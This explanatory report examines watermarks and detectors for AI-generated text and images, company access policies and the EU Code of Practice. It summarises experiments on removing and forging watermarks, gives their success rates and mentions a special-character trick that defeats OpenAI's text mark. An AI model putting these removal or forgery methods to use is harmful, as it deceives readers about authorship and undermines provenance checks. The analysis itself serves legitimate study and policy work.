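They also expect the detector to run far more often than the marking network, because social media sites, search engines and companies that collect training data may want to check most of what people share. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked images.

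Outsiders would find it hard to repeat Google's test. SynthID-O is available only to partners, and when Gowal and colleagues published their results, only trusted testers could use Google's verification service. But OpenAI's images also carry SynthID. A researcher could generate some, subject them to ordinary handling and count how many OpenAI's public checking page still recognises. They could then submit photographs to look for false positives. Because the page also reads C2PA metadata, testing the watermark alone would require copies without that metadata.

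### Forensic detectors

Forensic detectors are the easiest to test independently because their makers sell access to anyone. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, compares leading tools from the perspective of someone who has to set a policy on AI writing, for a school or a review site, and wants few false positives and few false negatives.

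Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on three kinds of text: human writing, AI writing from a prompt of a few words, and AI writing in a particular author's style. Epoch used each tool's default settings and counted only a clear "AI" verdict as a detection. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI, which Epoch counted as a miss because none of its passages were mixed. Someone who treats "Mixed" as a reason to look more closely would catch at least as many AI passages, but possibly with more false alarms.

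Any customer can repeat such a test when a new version of the detector or a new AI model comes out. Outsiders need OpenAI's permission to test ChatGPT's text watermark this way, so a buyer can learn more about the error rates of a forensic detector than about those of OpenAI's own detector.

### Surviving edits or resisting forgery

The European Commission needed to know whether any method of marking text meets the requirements of the AI Act. For the Commission, Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, reviewed the published research against five criteria:

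- Effectiveness is how well a method distinguishes AI text from human text.
- Robustness is how mature the method is and how well it withstands editing.
- Reliability is how consistently it works for different kinds of text, and how hard it is to learn and forge the mark.
- Accessibility is how easily people can run the check and understand the result.
- Interoperability is whether a single procedure could work for every provider and technology.

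Puccetti concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each criterion, but that none meets all five. All the methods could be accessible, but none can be interoperable unless providers agree with one another and with regulators. The hardest conflict is between robustness and reliability, because marks that nobody can forge are easier to remove by editing than marks that can be forged.

An edit can change what a text says without removing its watermark. In the green-list example, replacing three of the 200 words lowers the expected count of favoured words from 128 to about 127, still far above the threshold of 117. Those three words could change the name in an accusation, and the detector would still attribute the passage to the provider. A digital signature hidden in the text would no longer verify after such a change, but it would also fail after someone corrected three spelling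 mistakes.

Even within a single scheme, making a watermark harder to forge can make it easier to damage. Milis and colleagues tested forgers who had no detector and could only study a large collection of watermarked text. These forgers succeeded with most texts when the watermark combined its key with the previous two tokens, but with at most 3% when it used three. However, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 42% of the detector's tests on individual tokens intact with a two-token context, and 32% with a three-token context.

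Combining a watermark with signed metadata doesn't fully solve the problem either. As Puccetti points out, someone can remove the metadata and alter the text, and the watermark would still attribute the altered version to the provider.

### How much a detector helps an attacker

Li told 樊 that unrestricted access to the detector would make the watermark useless, because an attacker could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it. Milis and colleagues were the first to measure how much a detector helps an attacker.

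In the experiment, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B wrote watermarked answers to 1,000 everyday questions, averaging 360 tokens each. The forgery tests started from 1,000 human answers, which averaged 220 tokens. The detector's false positive rate was set to 0.1%. The experiment compared attackers who had no detector, a detector that answered yes or no, and one that scored every token. In each case, the attacker either had another model reword the whole text or replaced up to 10% of the words. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the watermark used a single key.

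| Type of tampering | Watermark | No detector | Yes or no | Word-level scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewording | Aaronson's scheme | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rewording | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Removal by small edits | Aaronson's scheme | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by small edits | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rewording | Aaronson's scheme | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
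| Forgery by rewording | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by small edits | Aaronson's scheme | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by small edits | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Rewording removed most marks even when attackers had no access to a detector. Getting a yes-or-no answer from a detector raised their success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points and let them stop sooner, so they changed the text slightly less. Every attempt requires a query, so a provider can slow attackers down by limiting queries.

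A yes-or-no detector also helps attackers in a way these success rates don't measure. They can see which reworded versions of a text it still flags and avoid using them. Someone who rewords a text without a detector can't tell whether the rewording worked and still runs a risk of detection, which is 30% with Aaronson's scheme.

Small edits rarely removed the mark unless the attacker had word-level scores. This seems to contradict OpenAI's results, where replacing a tenth of the words raised the share of missed texts from 8% to 34%, despite a more lenient threshold. The experiments differ in their models, their texts and how far the key controls the wording. In the single-key version of Aaronson's scheme, the key determines every word choice, whereas textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance. When Milis and colleagues divided the mark between two keys, small edits made without access to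 a detector removed it more often, in 6.7% of cases with Aaronson's scheme and 34.4% with the green list.

Forgery hardly ever worked without word-level scores. With them, success depended on the watermark's design. In the green-list scheme that Milis and colleagues tested, the favoured list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, so a 220-token human answer includes about 55 listed tokens (hits) by chance and needs about 20 more to pass as watermarked. Replacing 10% of the tokens changes only 22, and each replacement can add only one hit of its own, so nearly all of them would have to be hits. In Aaronson's scheme, one well-matched word can add much more to the total score. Rewording a whole text succeeded so often with the green list because it let the forger change far more words.

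Four of the five researchers were affiliated with Meta, which has its own watermark. They tested only their own implementations on open-weight models, so their percentages do not apply directly to the detectors that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run. The models and questions are public, so others can repeat the experiment. The rewording was fairly basic. Milis and colleagues note that other researchers have removed watermarks much more successfully by training models specifically for that task, also without needing a detector.

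### Publishing one key and keeping the other

The experiment rules out publishing a detector that reveals the whole watermark. Milis and colleagues therefore propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing only one. The generator picks one of the keys at random for each token and uses it to choose that token. Anyone can test for the public half, while the provider tests for both halves together.

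Suppose the green-list example uses two keys, each with its own favoured half of the vocabulary. A word chosen with the public key has a 64% chance of being on the public list but only a 50% chance of being on the private list, as in any other text. The reverse holds for words chosen with the private key. If each key is used for half of a 200-word passage, each list contains 57% of the words on average, or 114, and the two counts differ only by chance.

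Suppose that a forger uses the published key to rewrite a human text until the public count is 135. The forger can't see the private count, which remains at about 100. The total is then 235, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance, so the text appears to carry the mark. But the gap of 35 between the counts is also 3.5 standard deviations, and a genuine passage would have a gap that large in this direction only about twice in 10,000 cases. If someone uses the public key to remove a mark, the public count falls further than the private one, so the gap has the opposite sign.

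The provider therefore tests each text twice. It first checks the combined score for a watermark. If it finds one, it checks whether the public score is suspiciously high, which would indicate forgery. If not, it checks whether the public score is suspiciously low, which would indicate removal. To decide how large a gap is suspicious, the provider calculates the difference between the public and private scores of each token, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. Milis and colleagues set each test to a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the procedure wrongly flags about 0.2% of unmarked texts.

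Splitting the signal between two keys makes it harder to detect. With a single key, the marked passage in the example scored 3.96 standard deviations above chance. With two, the combined count is only 2.8 above, and the public count only 2. Because the evidence grows with the square root of the length, the provider needs passages twice as long to reach the same certainty, and the public needs passages four times as long. TextSeal2 avoids this loss for the provider by merging the keys before it chooses each word, so that anyone who has both can read the full signal, but the public test remains weaker.

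The two tests caught most forgeries by forgers who considered only the public score. Forgers who anticipated the comparison did better by keeping the public score high enough to pass the combined test but not so high that the gap revealed the forgery. With small edits, up to 44.7% of their forgeries passed both tests, but this fell to 28.8% when they raised the public score further. At most 5.9% of forgeries made by rewording passed.

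The two-key example suggests why careful forgers succeed almost half the time. With thresholds of 0.1%, a forgery passes both tests only if the total is at least 231 and the gap is no more than 30. This requires a private count above 100, which about 47% of human texts have by chance. Even a forger who judges the public score perfectly would fail with the other texts, and would not know which ones they were.

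The public can't see the private count either. In the experiment, 99.9% of the forgeries that used small edits passed the public test, whether or not the provider could have exposed them. So anyone who suspects forgery still has to ask the provider, as with a private detector. The published key is useful mainly where nobody has a motive to forge the mark.

The split protects less well against removal. Attackers who reworded text without a detector escaped both tests in 80.7% of cases. Those who had the public key and anticipated the comparison escaped in 88.1% of cases with the same amount of change to the text, and in 98.7% with slightly more. Milis and colleagues regard this as close to what attackers can already do, but with the slightly larger changes, the provider caught only about 1% of reworded texts, down from about 19%. When the public half of the detector gave only yes-or-no answers,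 attackers did about as well as those who had no detector.

Milis and colleagues also applied the design to the green list and SynthID-Text, and the two tests again caught most informed attacks. A provider would have to start marking text with two keys before it could publish one of them, because the test can't be added to text marked with a single key.

### What secrecy protects

Keeping a detector private does little to stop people from removing a watermark if they are willing to rewrite the text. They usually succeed without access to a detector. OpenAI's watermark became undetectable in 83% of texts after a quarter of the words were blindly replaced. A private detector mainly leaves people unsure whether they have removed the watermark. That uncertainty may deter a student who fears punishment, but it will hardly deter someone who posts spam in bulk and doesn't mind losing some of it.

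Word-level scores let an attacker remove the watermark while leaving most of the wording alone. That is a good reason to withhold the full key and detailed scores, but a much weaker reason to withhold a yes-or-no answer, especially if the provider limits the number of queries. Li's objection applies to a service without such limits, and he accepts that OpenAI could widen access if it restricted who may use the detector and how often.

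Secrecy protects better against forgery. Forgers in the experiment succeeded at most about 1% of the time without word-level scores and up to 78.6% of the time with them. Only the key and the scores have to stay secret, so a hosted detector that answers just yes or no could be open to everyone and still keep most of this protection. The evidence for this is limited to forgers who tried new versions until one passed, and a more patient attacker might learn more from a long series of answers.

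Secrecy can't stop a forger from changing a few words in a watermarked passage, because doing so requires neither the key nor the detector. The watermark remains because the provider designed it to survive small edits. A provider that logs its outputs could compare the passage with the original, but a watermark detector, private or public, would show only that the watermark is there.

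## Deciding as a developer whether to mark and whom to let check

Companies have reasons besides tampering to keep their text detectors closed. A detector that answers only yes or no, with a limit on queries, gives attackers little help, yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer the public one for text. Their other reasons are easier to follow if we separate the decision to mark the output from the decision about whom to let test for the mark. A company can mark everything and let nobody else check, but it cannot let others check without marking, because a detector finds nothing in text that the company never marked.

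### The watermark OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to recognise ChatGPT's writing but had not released it. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about one, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. A person familiar with the project told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

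The programmer Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys from April 2023. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, who were more wary. Of these, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Survey answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, and people who use a product less may not leave it, but few companies would ignore such a result. Willison concluded that marking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since anyone determined to cheat could switch to a model without a watermark.

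OpenAI gave other reasons. According to *ChatGPT writing detector ready, waiting for release date*, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was taking a "deliberate approach". OpenAI explained more fully in an August 4, 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described its watermark as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but easy to defeat by changing the whole text. A user could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then remove those characters from the output. The last trick probably works because the detector then recomputes the pattern from the wrong neighbouring tokens.

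OpenAI also feared that the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It expected that even a low error rate would produce many false positives in total. It was studying signed metadata as an alternative for text because metadata does not produce false positives. Meanwhile, it prioritised images and sound, which it said were widely considered riskier.

Marking may not be worth the trouble if the mark is easy to remove. But stigma and false positives arise only when somebody runs the detector and acts on the result, so OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text in 2024, kept the detector to itself and decided about access later. Because it did not, watermark detectors will never recognise the text ChatGPT wrote without a mark.

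### A two-company example

The survey suggests why a company might hesitate to mark its output before its rivals do. Suppose two companies with equally good AI systems share a market. The profits here are in illustrative units, not estimates. If neither company marks, each earns 10. If only one does, some of its users move to the other, so the company that marks earns 7 and its rival earns 13. If both mark, users gain nothing by switching, but some use AI less, and each company earns 9.

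| One company's choice | Its payoff if the rival does not mark | Its payoff if the rival marks |
|---|---|---|
| Not marking | 10 | 13 |
| Marking | 7 | 9 |
| Not marking, with a penalty of 5 | 5 | 8 |

Without a penalty, a company earns more by not marking, whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 7 if the rival doesn't mark, and 13 instead of 9 if the rival does. The companies also have no reason to agree to mark, since each would earn 9 instead of 10. Readers would benefit from the marks, but they have no part in the decision.

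A penalty of 5 for not marking now makes marking the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the rival does not mark, a company earns 7 by marking and 5 by not marking. If the rival marks, it earns 9 and 8. Any penalty above 4 has the same effect. With a penalty of 3.5, a company would do better to mark only if its rival did not, so one of the two would probably leave its output unmarked. Companies also consider how likely they are to be fined, so if a regulator caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed 40.

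The example leaves out what a company may gain from marking, such as recognising its own output later. It also treats all customers alike, although some want the mark. OpenAI lets companies that build its models into their products turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, and Rijo reports that OpenAI presents this as a way for them to meet their own transparency obligations.

After the EU's AI Act made marking compulsory, OpenAI announced a watermark in 2026 for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex. It did not make the watermark a default elsewhere, where not marking still carries no penalty. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because, according to its August announcement, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. In an article for IBM, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) thought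 that most providers would probably apply the change worldwide as Anthropic had, three weeks before OpenAI made its announcement.

### Why a duty to mark does not open the detector

A company can avoid a penalty for unmarked text by adding a mark that only it can read. Such a mark gives users little reason to leave, because their teachers, clients and employers cannot test for it.

Google's experience supports this. The company has marked text generated by its AI system Gemini since 2024, and Bergmann observes that this caused essentially no controversy, although Gemini now has a billion users. Many of them may not know about the mark.

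Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 met with more resistance. Dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of the watermark, and Business Insider interviewed four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Some worried that clients would find traces of AI in their work, such as programming projects, according to an account of the interviews by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared that the mark would remain in his own writing after Claude had only translated or spell-checked it, and would cause trouble in workplaces with strict AI rules. He cancelled a subscription that starts at $100 a month and moved to other companies' tools, including Grok.

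These users objected mainly to what other people might find out. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Anthropic was planning a free service through which users and third parties could check text for the mark, so the users had reason to expect an open detector. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations. The company has an interest in saying so, but a few dozen posts are weak evidence that cancellations rose. The posts also don't test the prediction from OpenAI's survey, which was about a rival that did not mark its text, because by August 2026 Claude's main rivals either already marked theirs or had signed the EU's code of practice on marking.

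The two-company example can also include the second decision, whom to let check. Suppose both companies mark their text, keep their detectors closed and lose hardly any users, so each earns nearly 10. If one company opens its detector, users who do not want others to recognise their AI use have a reason to switch to its rival. In the worst case, its payoff falls to 7 and its rival's rises to 13. The penalty of 5 does not apply, because both companies have met the duty to mark. A law meant to let outsiders check has to require access separately, as the EU's code does for certain kinds of organisation.

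### Reasons to keep a detector closed

Providers worry about tampering as well as losing users. Bergmann reports that tools for removing Claude's watermark went viral on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of the announcement, even though the detector was still closed. An open detector would, however, let people who use these tools check whether they work.

Wrongful accusations are a stronger reason. A false positive can harm someone who never used AI, and a correct result can mislead too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a communications team that drafts a press release itself and has Claude tidy it up. The text may then carry the mark, and a reader could take that as proof that people did not write it. More people will make this mistake if more people can run the detector.

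But restricting access does not necessarily keep the detector away from accusers. Educational organisations and law enforcement are among those who can apply to use Anthropic's detector, and their accusations can have serious consequences. If a university has access but a student does not, the student cannot repeat the test, try it on an earlier draft or find out how often it flags their other essays. Keeping the watermark detector closed therefore makes some accusations harder to contest. It also prevents others, although teachers without access can still use forensic detectors.

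Developers can partly protect customers' privacy through design. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and OpenAI's detector reports neither the user nor the prompt. An open detector would still reveal that somebody used AI, which a consultant or translator may consider private. But the consultant's client also has an interest in knowing, and the AI Act requires marking so that others can recognise AI-generated text.

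Providers may also worry about liability. Someone who loses a job over a false positive could sue the company that ran the test as well as the employer. A victim of fraud could use a positive result to argue that the company's system wrote the fraudulent messages. A provider can reduce the first risk by stating clearly what a result means. Anthropic, for example, warns that a detected mark is not fully conclusive and that Claude may not be the original author. Keeping the detector private does not reliably protect a provider from the second risk, because a court may order the provider to run it.

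With a closed detector, only the provider can also test text from the web to learn which websites, industries and countries use its system, and to look for signs that a competitor has trained a model on its output. If the detector were open, competitors could gather the same information and use it to find customers worth approaching. This is a good commercial reason to prevent bulk searches, but not to refuse someone who wants to check a single page. A daily limit on queries would preserve most of the provider's advantage, at least until competitors spread their searches over many accounts.

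### Reasons to open it

The main argument for opening a detector is that people have more reason to trust a test they can try themselves. OpenAI makes this case for images in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), where it argues that durable marks are not enough because people also need a way to detect them.

Open access also exposes a detector's failures, because journalists can test it without the permission they would need for a closed one. EBU (2026), a review of public checkers by the association of European public broadcasters, describes a Reuters test of the checker Meta released that summer. Reuters found that it missed some of Meta's own AI-generated images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The EBU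 itself found that Google's detector could miss a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image.

An open detector can also help against false attribution. If someone passes off a generated picture as a news photograph, anyone who finds the watermark can show where the picture came from. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) lists reducing misattribution as one aim of Google's watermark. The provider also benefits, because a test that outsiders can repeat is more convincing than the provider's own claim.

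The defence works much less well when a provider's system did *not* make the content. A missing mark may mean that someone removed it, so OpenAI's image checker gives an inconclusive result when it finds none. A missing mark therefore cannot clear a photographer whose genuine picture is called a fake, or a company falsely blamed for a harmful text.

Online platforms want to identify AI content as well. Axios reports that the newsletter service Substack has built in Pangram's forensic detector, that the professional network LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting "AI slop", and that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. If providers do not let platforms test for their marks, the platforms must rely on forensic detectors and users' reports. Providers could meet this demand without public access by approving each large platform individually, but a small forum would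 then depend on the goodwill of several AI companies, some of which might compete with it.

### What the companies chose

By December 2026, the largest providers had opened their detectors for images and sound but not for text.

| Company | Who can check text | Who can check images, audio and video | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Text is not among the formats its public detector lists | Anyone | Published code for SynthID-Text |
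| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone, for images and audio | Public checker also accepts PDFs; plans to publish textGrain's code |
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations and select enterprises, in a private preview | Anyone, through signed metadata in supported files | Free web page for checking files |
| Meta | Text is not among the formats its public checker accepts | Anyone, in a preview | Published code for TextSeal |
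| ByteDance | Text is not among the formats its public checker accepts | Anyone, for images and video, in a preview | None |

When Google announced its SynthID Detector portal in May 2025, it admitted only early testers and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. The portal was to cover text, images, audio and video, and to highlight the parts most likely to carry the mark. Google then built checks into Gemini, its Chrome browser and its search engine. It has since opened the portal to everyone, as Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes, but the formats listed there are images, video and audio, not text.

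OpenAI took a similar route with images. In May 2024 it invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a forensic classifier for pictures from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. The classifier recognised about 98% of these pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, but it attributed 5–10% of other companies' AI images to DALL·E 3. Two years later, OpenAI had added Google's watermark to its images and previewed a public checker. In July 2026 it added audio and a service that lets other companies build the check into their own software. The checker now also accepts PDFs, but not plain text.

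For text, OpenAI decides on each application individually. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom could apply if it meets the company's criteria.

Anthropic gives access to more kinds of user, including media and civil society groups in the EU. It also gives access to select enterprises that must check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. It plans to widen access over time. Its free file checker is already open to everyone.

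Meta and Google have published the code for their text watermarks, TextSeal and SynthID-Text. Other developers can use the code with their own keys, but they can't use it to test Meta's or Google's output. Meta uses a separate watermark called Content Seal for images, video and audio, and anyone can check for it by uploading a file or pasting a link into Meta's checker.

### Why text is the most closely held

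Rijo reports that OpenAI treats text differently because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited". A public text detector would therefore miss a lot of AI writing, and people might wrongly take a missing mark as proof of human authorship.

Frequent misses do not fully explain the difference, though. Public image checkers also miss marks, and the companies released them with a warning. Google was also willing to let selected testers check text in 2025, so it considered its detector good enough for some outside use.

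The consequences of a positive result also differ between images and text. People usually check a picture to find out whether an event took place, and a positive result protects viewers from deception. When people check an essay, a job application or a report for a client, they often want to know whether the author did the work, and a positive result may count against a paying customer of the company that supplies the detector. The risks of unfair accusations and of losing users are therefore greater for text. OpenAI has cited false accusations as a reason for caution since 2024. It has not publicly cited the loss of users, although its own survey pointed to that risk.

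Both motives lead to the same policy, so the policy does not show which matters more. A provider's response to improvements in its detector's accuracy would be better evidence. If errors are the main obstacle, a provider could open a detector that accepts only long passages and uses a very strict threshold. A provider that fears losing users would have less reason to do so, because those users would find the detector's positive results harder to dispute.

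## Connecting the detectors of competing companies

Someone checking a picture or paragraph of unknown origin doesn't know which company's open detector to use, so a thorough check means trying all of them. Fact-checkers do this by hand, uploading the same image to one company's system after another, according to IPTC, the news industry's standards body. Even companies that use the same method to mark text, as Google and Anthropic do, can't read each other's marks without sharing their keys.

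Detectors could come to far outnumber the well-known AI companies. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same freely available model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with their own key. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to consult a hundred detectors to learn whether that model wrote it.

### More detectors, more false alarms

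Every additional detector adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose there are 20 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human work, and their errors are independent. A human text has a 0.99 probability of passing one detector and a 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 probability of passing all 20, so 18.2% of human texts are flagged by at least one detector. If a school ran 10,000 human essays through all 20, about 1,820 would be flagged, compared with about 100 for a single detector. With Hof's hundred detectors, the share rises to 63%.

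To keep the total at 1%, each detector needs a false positive rate p such that

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.01,

which gives p ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%. In the green-list example, this raises the threshold for a 200-word passage from 117 hits to 124, and the detection rate falls from 95% to about 75%. With a hundred detectors, the threshold is 127 and the detection rate about 59%. Longer texts make up for the loss. With 20 detectors, a passage of 300 words brings the rate back to about 95%.

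OpenAI's text detector starts from a lower detection rate, about 80% for 200-token psychology passages, according to Rijo. Lowering the false-positive target to 0.05% would reduce this to roughly 45% if the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width. OpenAI has not published a measurement at that target, and the real figure could differ considerably.

It is reasonable to assume that watermark detectors with unrelated keys make errors independently, because each key divides the vocabulary differently. Forensic detectors look for similar traces and probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make their combined false positive rate lower than if their errors were independent. The combined rate would be highest, at 20%, if no two of the 20 detectors ever flagged the same human text.

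### The options in the EU's code

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts completed in June 2026, requires providers that sign it to connect their detectors in at least one of four ways by February 2, 2027 (Measure 3.4). They got extra time because only signed metadata had established standards when the Code came out. In the meantime, they must publish instructions for connecting to their other detectors.

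One option is a common access method, in which all detectors use the same format for requests and the same format for results. A shared service can then send a query to the relevant providers and combine their answers. Puccetti describes how a trusted authority could run such a service for text. The service would first look for valid signed metadata. If it found none, it would send the text to every participating provider, and each would run its own test with its own key.

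The service and every provider it queries would see the text. A lawyer checking a confidential letter against 20 detectors would have to show it to 20 companies. The Code requires providers to delete submitted content right after the test, and encourages them to test a derivative that does not reveal the content's meaning. Any provider can adopt a public access method, but whoever operates the service can decide which detectors to connect. Providers can also refuse text queries from people they have not approved, so routing would not by itself open text detection to the public.

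Someone who wants to remove a mark could use the service to test an edited text on all the detectors at once. Providers would therefore have to limit queries per person, because limiting only the service would either block honest users or let an attacker hide among them. Forgers would not learn any keys, but a dishonest participant could ruin the combined result by connecting a detector that flags everything. Puccetti's authority would therefore set standards for taking part. Some people at a workshop for his study thought this too demanding, so he also describes a version with several trusted services. Each might cover only some providers, so users could again have to try one service after another.

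Routing saves the user work but doesn't reduce the number of tests. If the service queries 20 providers and reports any positive result, it still wrongly flags 18.2% of human work unless the providers agree on stricter thresholds.

Most of these tests can be avoided by adding a publicly readable signpost, a second mark that indicates only which detector to use. Seven bits can distinguish 128 providers. If people can read the signpost on their own machines, only the provider it names sees the content, and a single test at a 1% threshold is enough. Whoever maintains the list of providers and their numbers could exclude a company by leaving it out.

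Signed metadata can serve as a signpost while it stays attached, but a signpost that survives a screenshot or a copied paragraph has to be in the content itself. In plain text, such a signpost would compete with the main watermark for the same word choices, as the public and private keys do in the two-key design. The Code forbids solutions that make other watermarks less robust, which may rule out a strong signpost in short texts.

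Anyone can read the signpost, so an attacker can check whether they have removed it. The private watermark may survive, but people who rely on signposts won't know which detector to use. They would have to go back to trying every detector, which causes more false alarms.

Adding a false signpost to human work achieves little, because the detector it names will find no watermark. It deceives only people who mistake the signpost for proof. Replacing a genuine signpost can do more damage. If an OpenAI image carries Google's signpost, a user may check Google's detector, get a negative result and stop there. A user who found no signpost would have more reason to keep looking.

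The Code also allows signatories to form a consortium that runs a shared detector. The experts were already considering this in December 2025, when they requested advice on "shared aggregated verifier(s)" in the first draft of the Code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025).

If the members hand over their keys, only the consortium's operator sees the content, and it can set all the thresholds together to keep the total false positive rate at 1%. But a single leak could give forgers and removers every member's key. Members can avoid this risk by keeping their keys and having the consortium forward queries to them, but then the members see the content, as with routing.

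A consortium has to admit any other signatory of the Code, including small firms, but companies that haven't signed have no right to join. Its detector also has to work with detectors outside the consortium. There is no signpost to remove or replace, so attackers have to defeat the watermarks themselves.

Finally, signatories may choose any other solution that connects their detectors about as well. For example, several companies could adopt one watermark that a single detector recognises.

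### Progress by December 2026

Google has gone furthest with a shared watermark. On October 6, 2026, it opened its SynthID Detector to everyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the tool recognises marks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will follow.

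The portal makes checking one file much easier, but its terms ban bulk checks by software. It also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. Its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector."

Google's portal also differs from the consortium described in the Code. Google runs it, and the companies it covers are Google's partners. On November 18, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the part of the Code that applies to AI providers. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral were among them, but the portal doesn't cover their output. It covers Nvidia and Kakao, which were not on the list.

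The Commission's list doesn't show which option each signatory has chosen. The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September, where signatories could voluntarily share practices and work on better solutions. Paul Friedl argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) that regulators should lead such a forum and oblige AI companies, platforms and others to take part, because their interests only partly overlap.

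OpenAI has made less progress than Google in connecting its detector with those of competitors. Its public checker covered only OpenAI's own content when it launched in May, but the company said it would support efforts "in the upcoming months" to make verification possible across platforms. The developer version, released in July, makes routing easier but doesn't add detection of any other company's marks.

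### Depending on a rival's watermark

OpenAI has used SynthID for images since May 2026 and for audio since July. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes this as the first time a major rival of Google has embedded the watermark in its output. OpenAI already had some experience with its own marks, including an audio watermark for its Voice Engine. By adopting SynthID, it gained a tested watermark and, since October, inclusion in Google's public detector.

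Neither company's announcement describes the terms of the partnership, so its risks are partly conjecture. Google's portal tests for OpenAI's marks, and Google also collects images from across the web for its search engine. It could therefore measure where people publish OpenAI's images, market information that a provider normally has only about its own output. There is no public evidence that Google does this, and the contract may forbid it.

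OpenAI also depends on Google to maintain the technology. If Google raised its price or ended the partnership, OpenAI would need a new watermark for future images and continued access to a SynthID detector for old ones. The Code offers some protection by requiring a signatory that replaces its detector to ensure that the new one still recognises content marked earlier, but this doesn't settle what a partner would have to pay.

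A shared watermark also exposes several companies to the same flaw. EBU mentions tools whose makers claim they remove SynthID. If one worked reliably, it might work on images from every company that uses the same version. OpenAI has limited its dependence on SynthID by also using C2PA metadata for images and its own textGrain for text.

### Lower costs or a stronger lead for large firms

Small AI companies have a lot to gain from shared technology, because without it each would have to develop and test its own watermark and maintain a detector that few people have heard of. The Code requires signatories to give authorities, journalists, researchers and several other groups free and unlimited access to their detectors, although small providers may charge heavy users outside these groups. It also lets signatories rely on other companies' marks and detectors, as long as they remain responsible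 for the result. A small firm can also use published code, such as Google's SynthID-Text, instead of inventing its own method.

About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July were small, young companies. The European Commission takes this as a sign that the Code makes compliance easier for firms of all sizes. It does suggest that the Code didn't deter small firms, but signing takes little effort, and the number of signatures doesn't show how much these firms will spend on detectors. Many of them also signed the other part of the Code, which covers labelling published content.

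The same arrangements could strengthen the largest companies. *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) predicts that many firms whose products use another company's model will need that company's help to comply. A firm that relies on its supplier for marking and detection has another reason not to switch. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) also points out that restricting access to a detector requires secure systems for managing keys, thresholds and users. Much of the cost of these systems is the same however many customers a firm has, which could put smaller firms at a disadvantage.

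Google's control of the best-known detector may matter more than the cost of the technology. Rijo reports that, according to Google, people make a million verification requests a day. If the public gets used to checking in one place, few people will look for the marks of companies that aren't covered there. Business customers who want their content to be easy to verify might then prefer a supplier that Google covers.

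So far this is only a plausible prediction. Google's named partners are established companies, but a new programme may start with large partners because they produce the most content. The evidence of entrenchment would be stronger if small firms applied and Google refused them or charged more than they could afford. The Code reduces this risk by requiring its consortium to be open to every signatory, but a private partnership has that duty only if its members use it to meet the consortium option.

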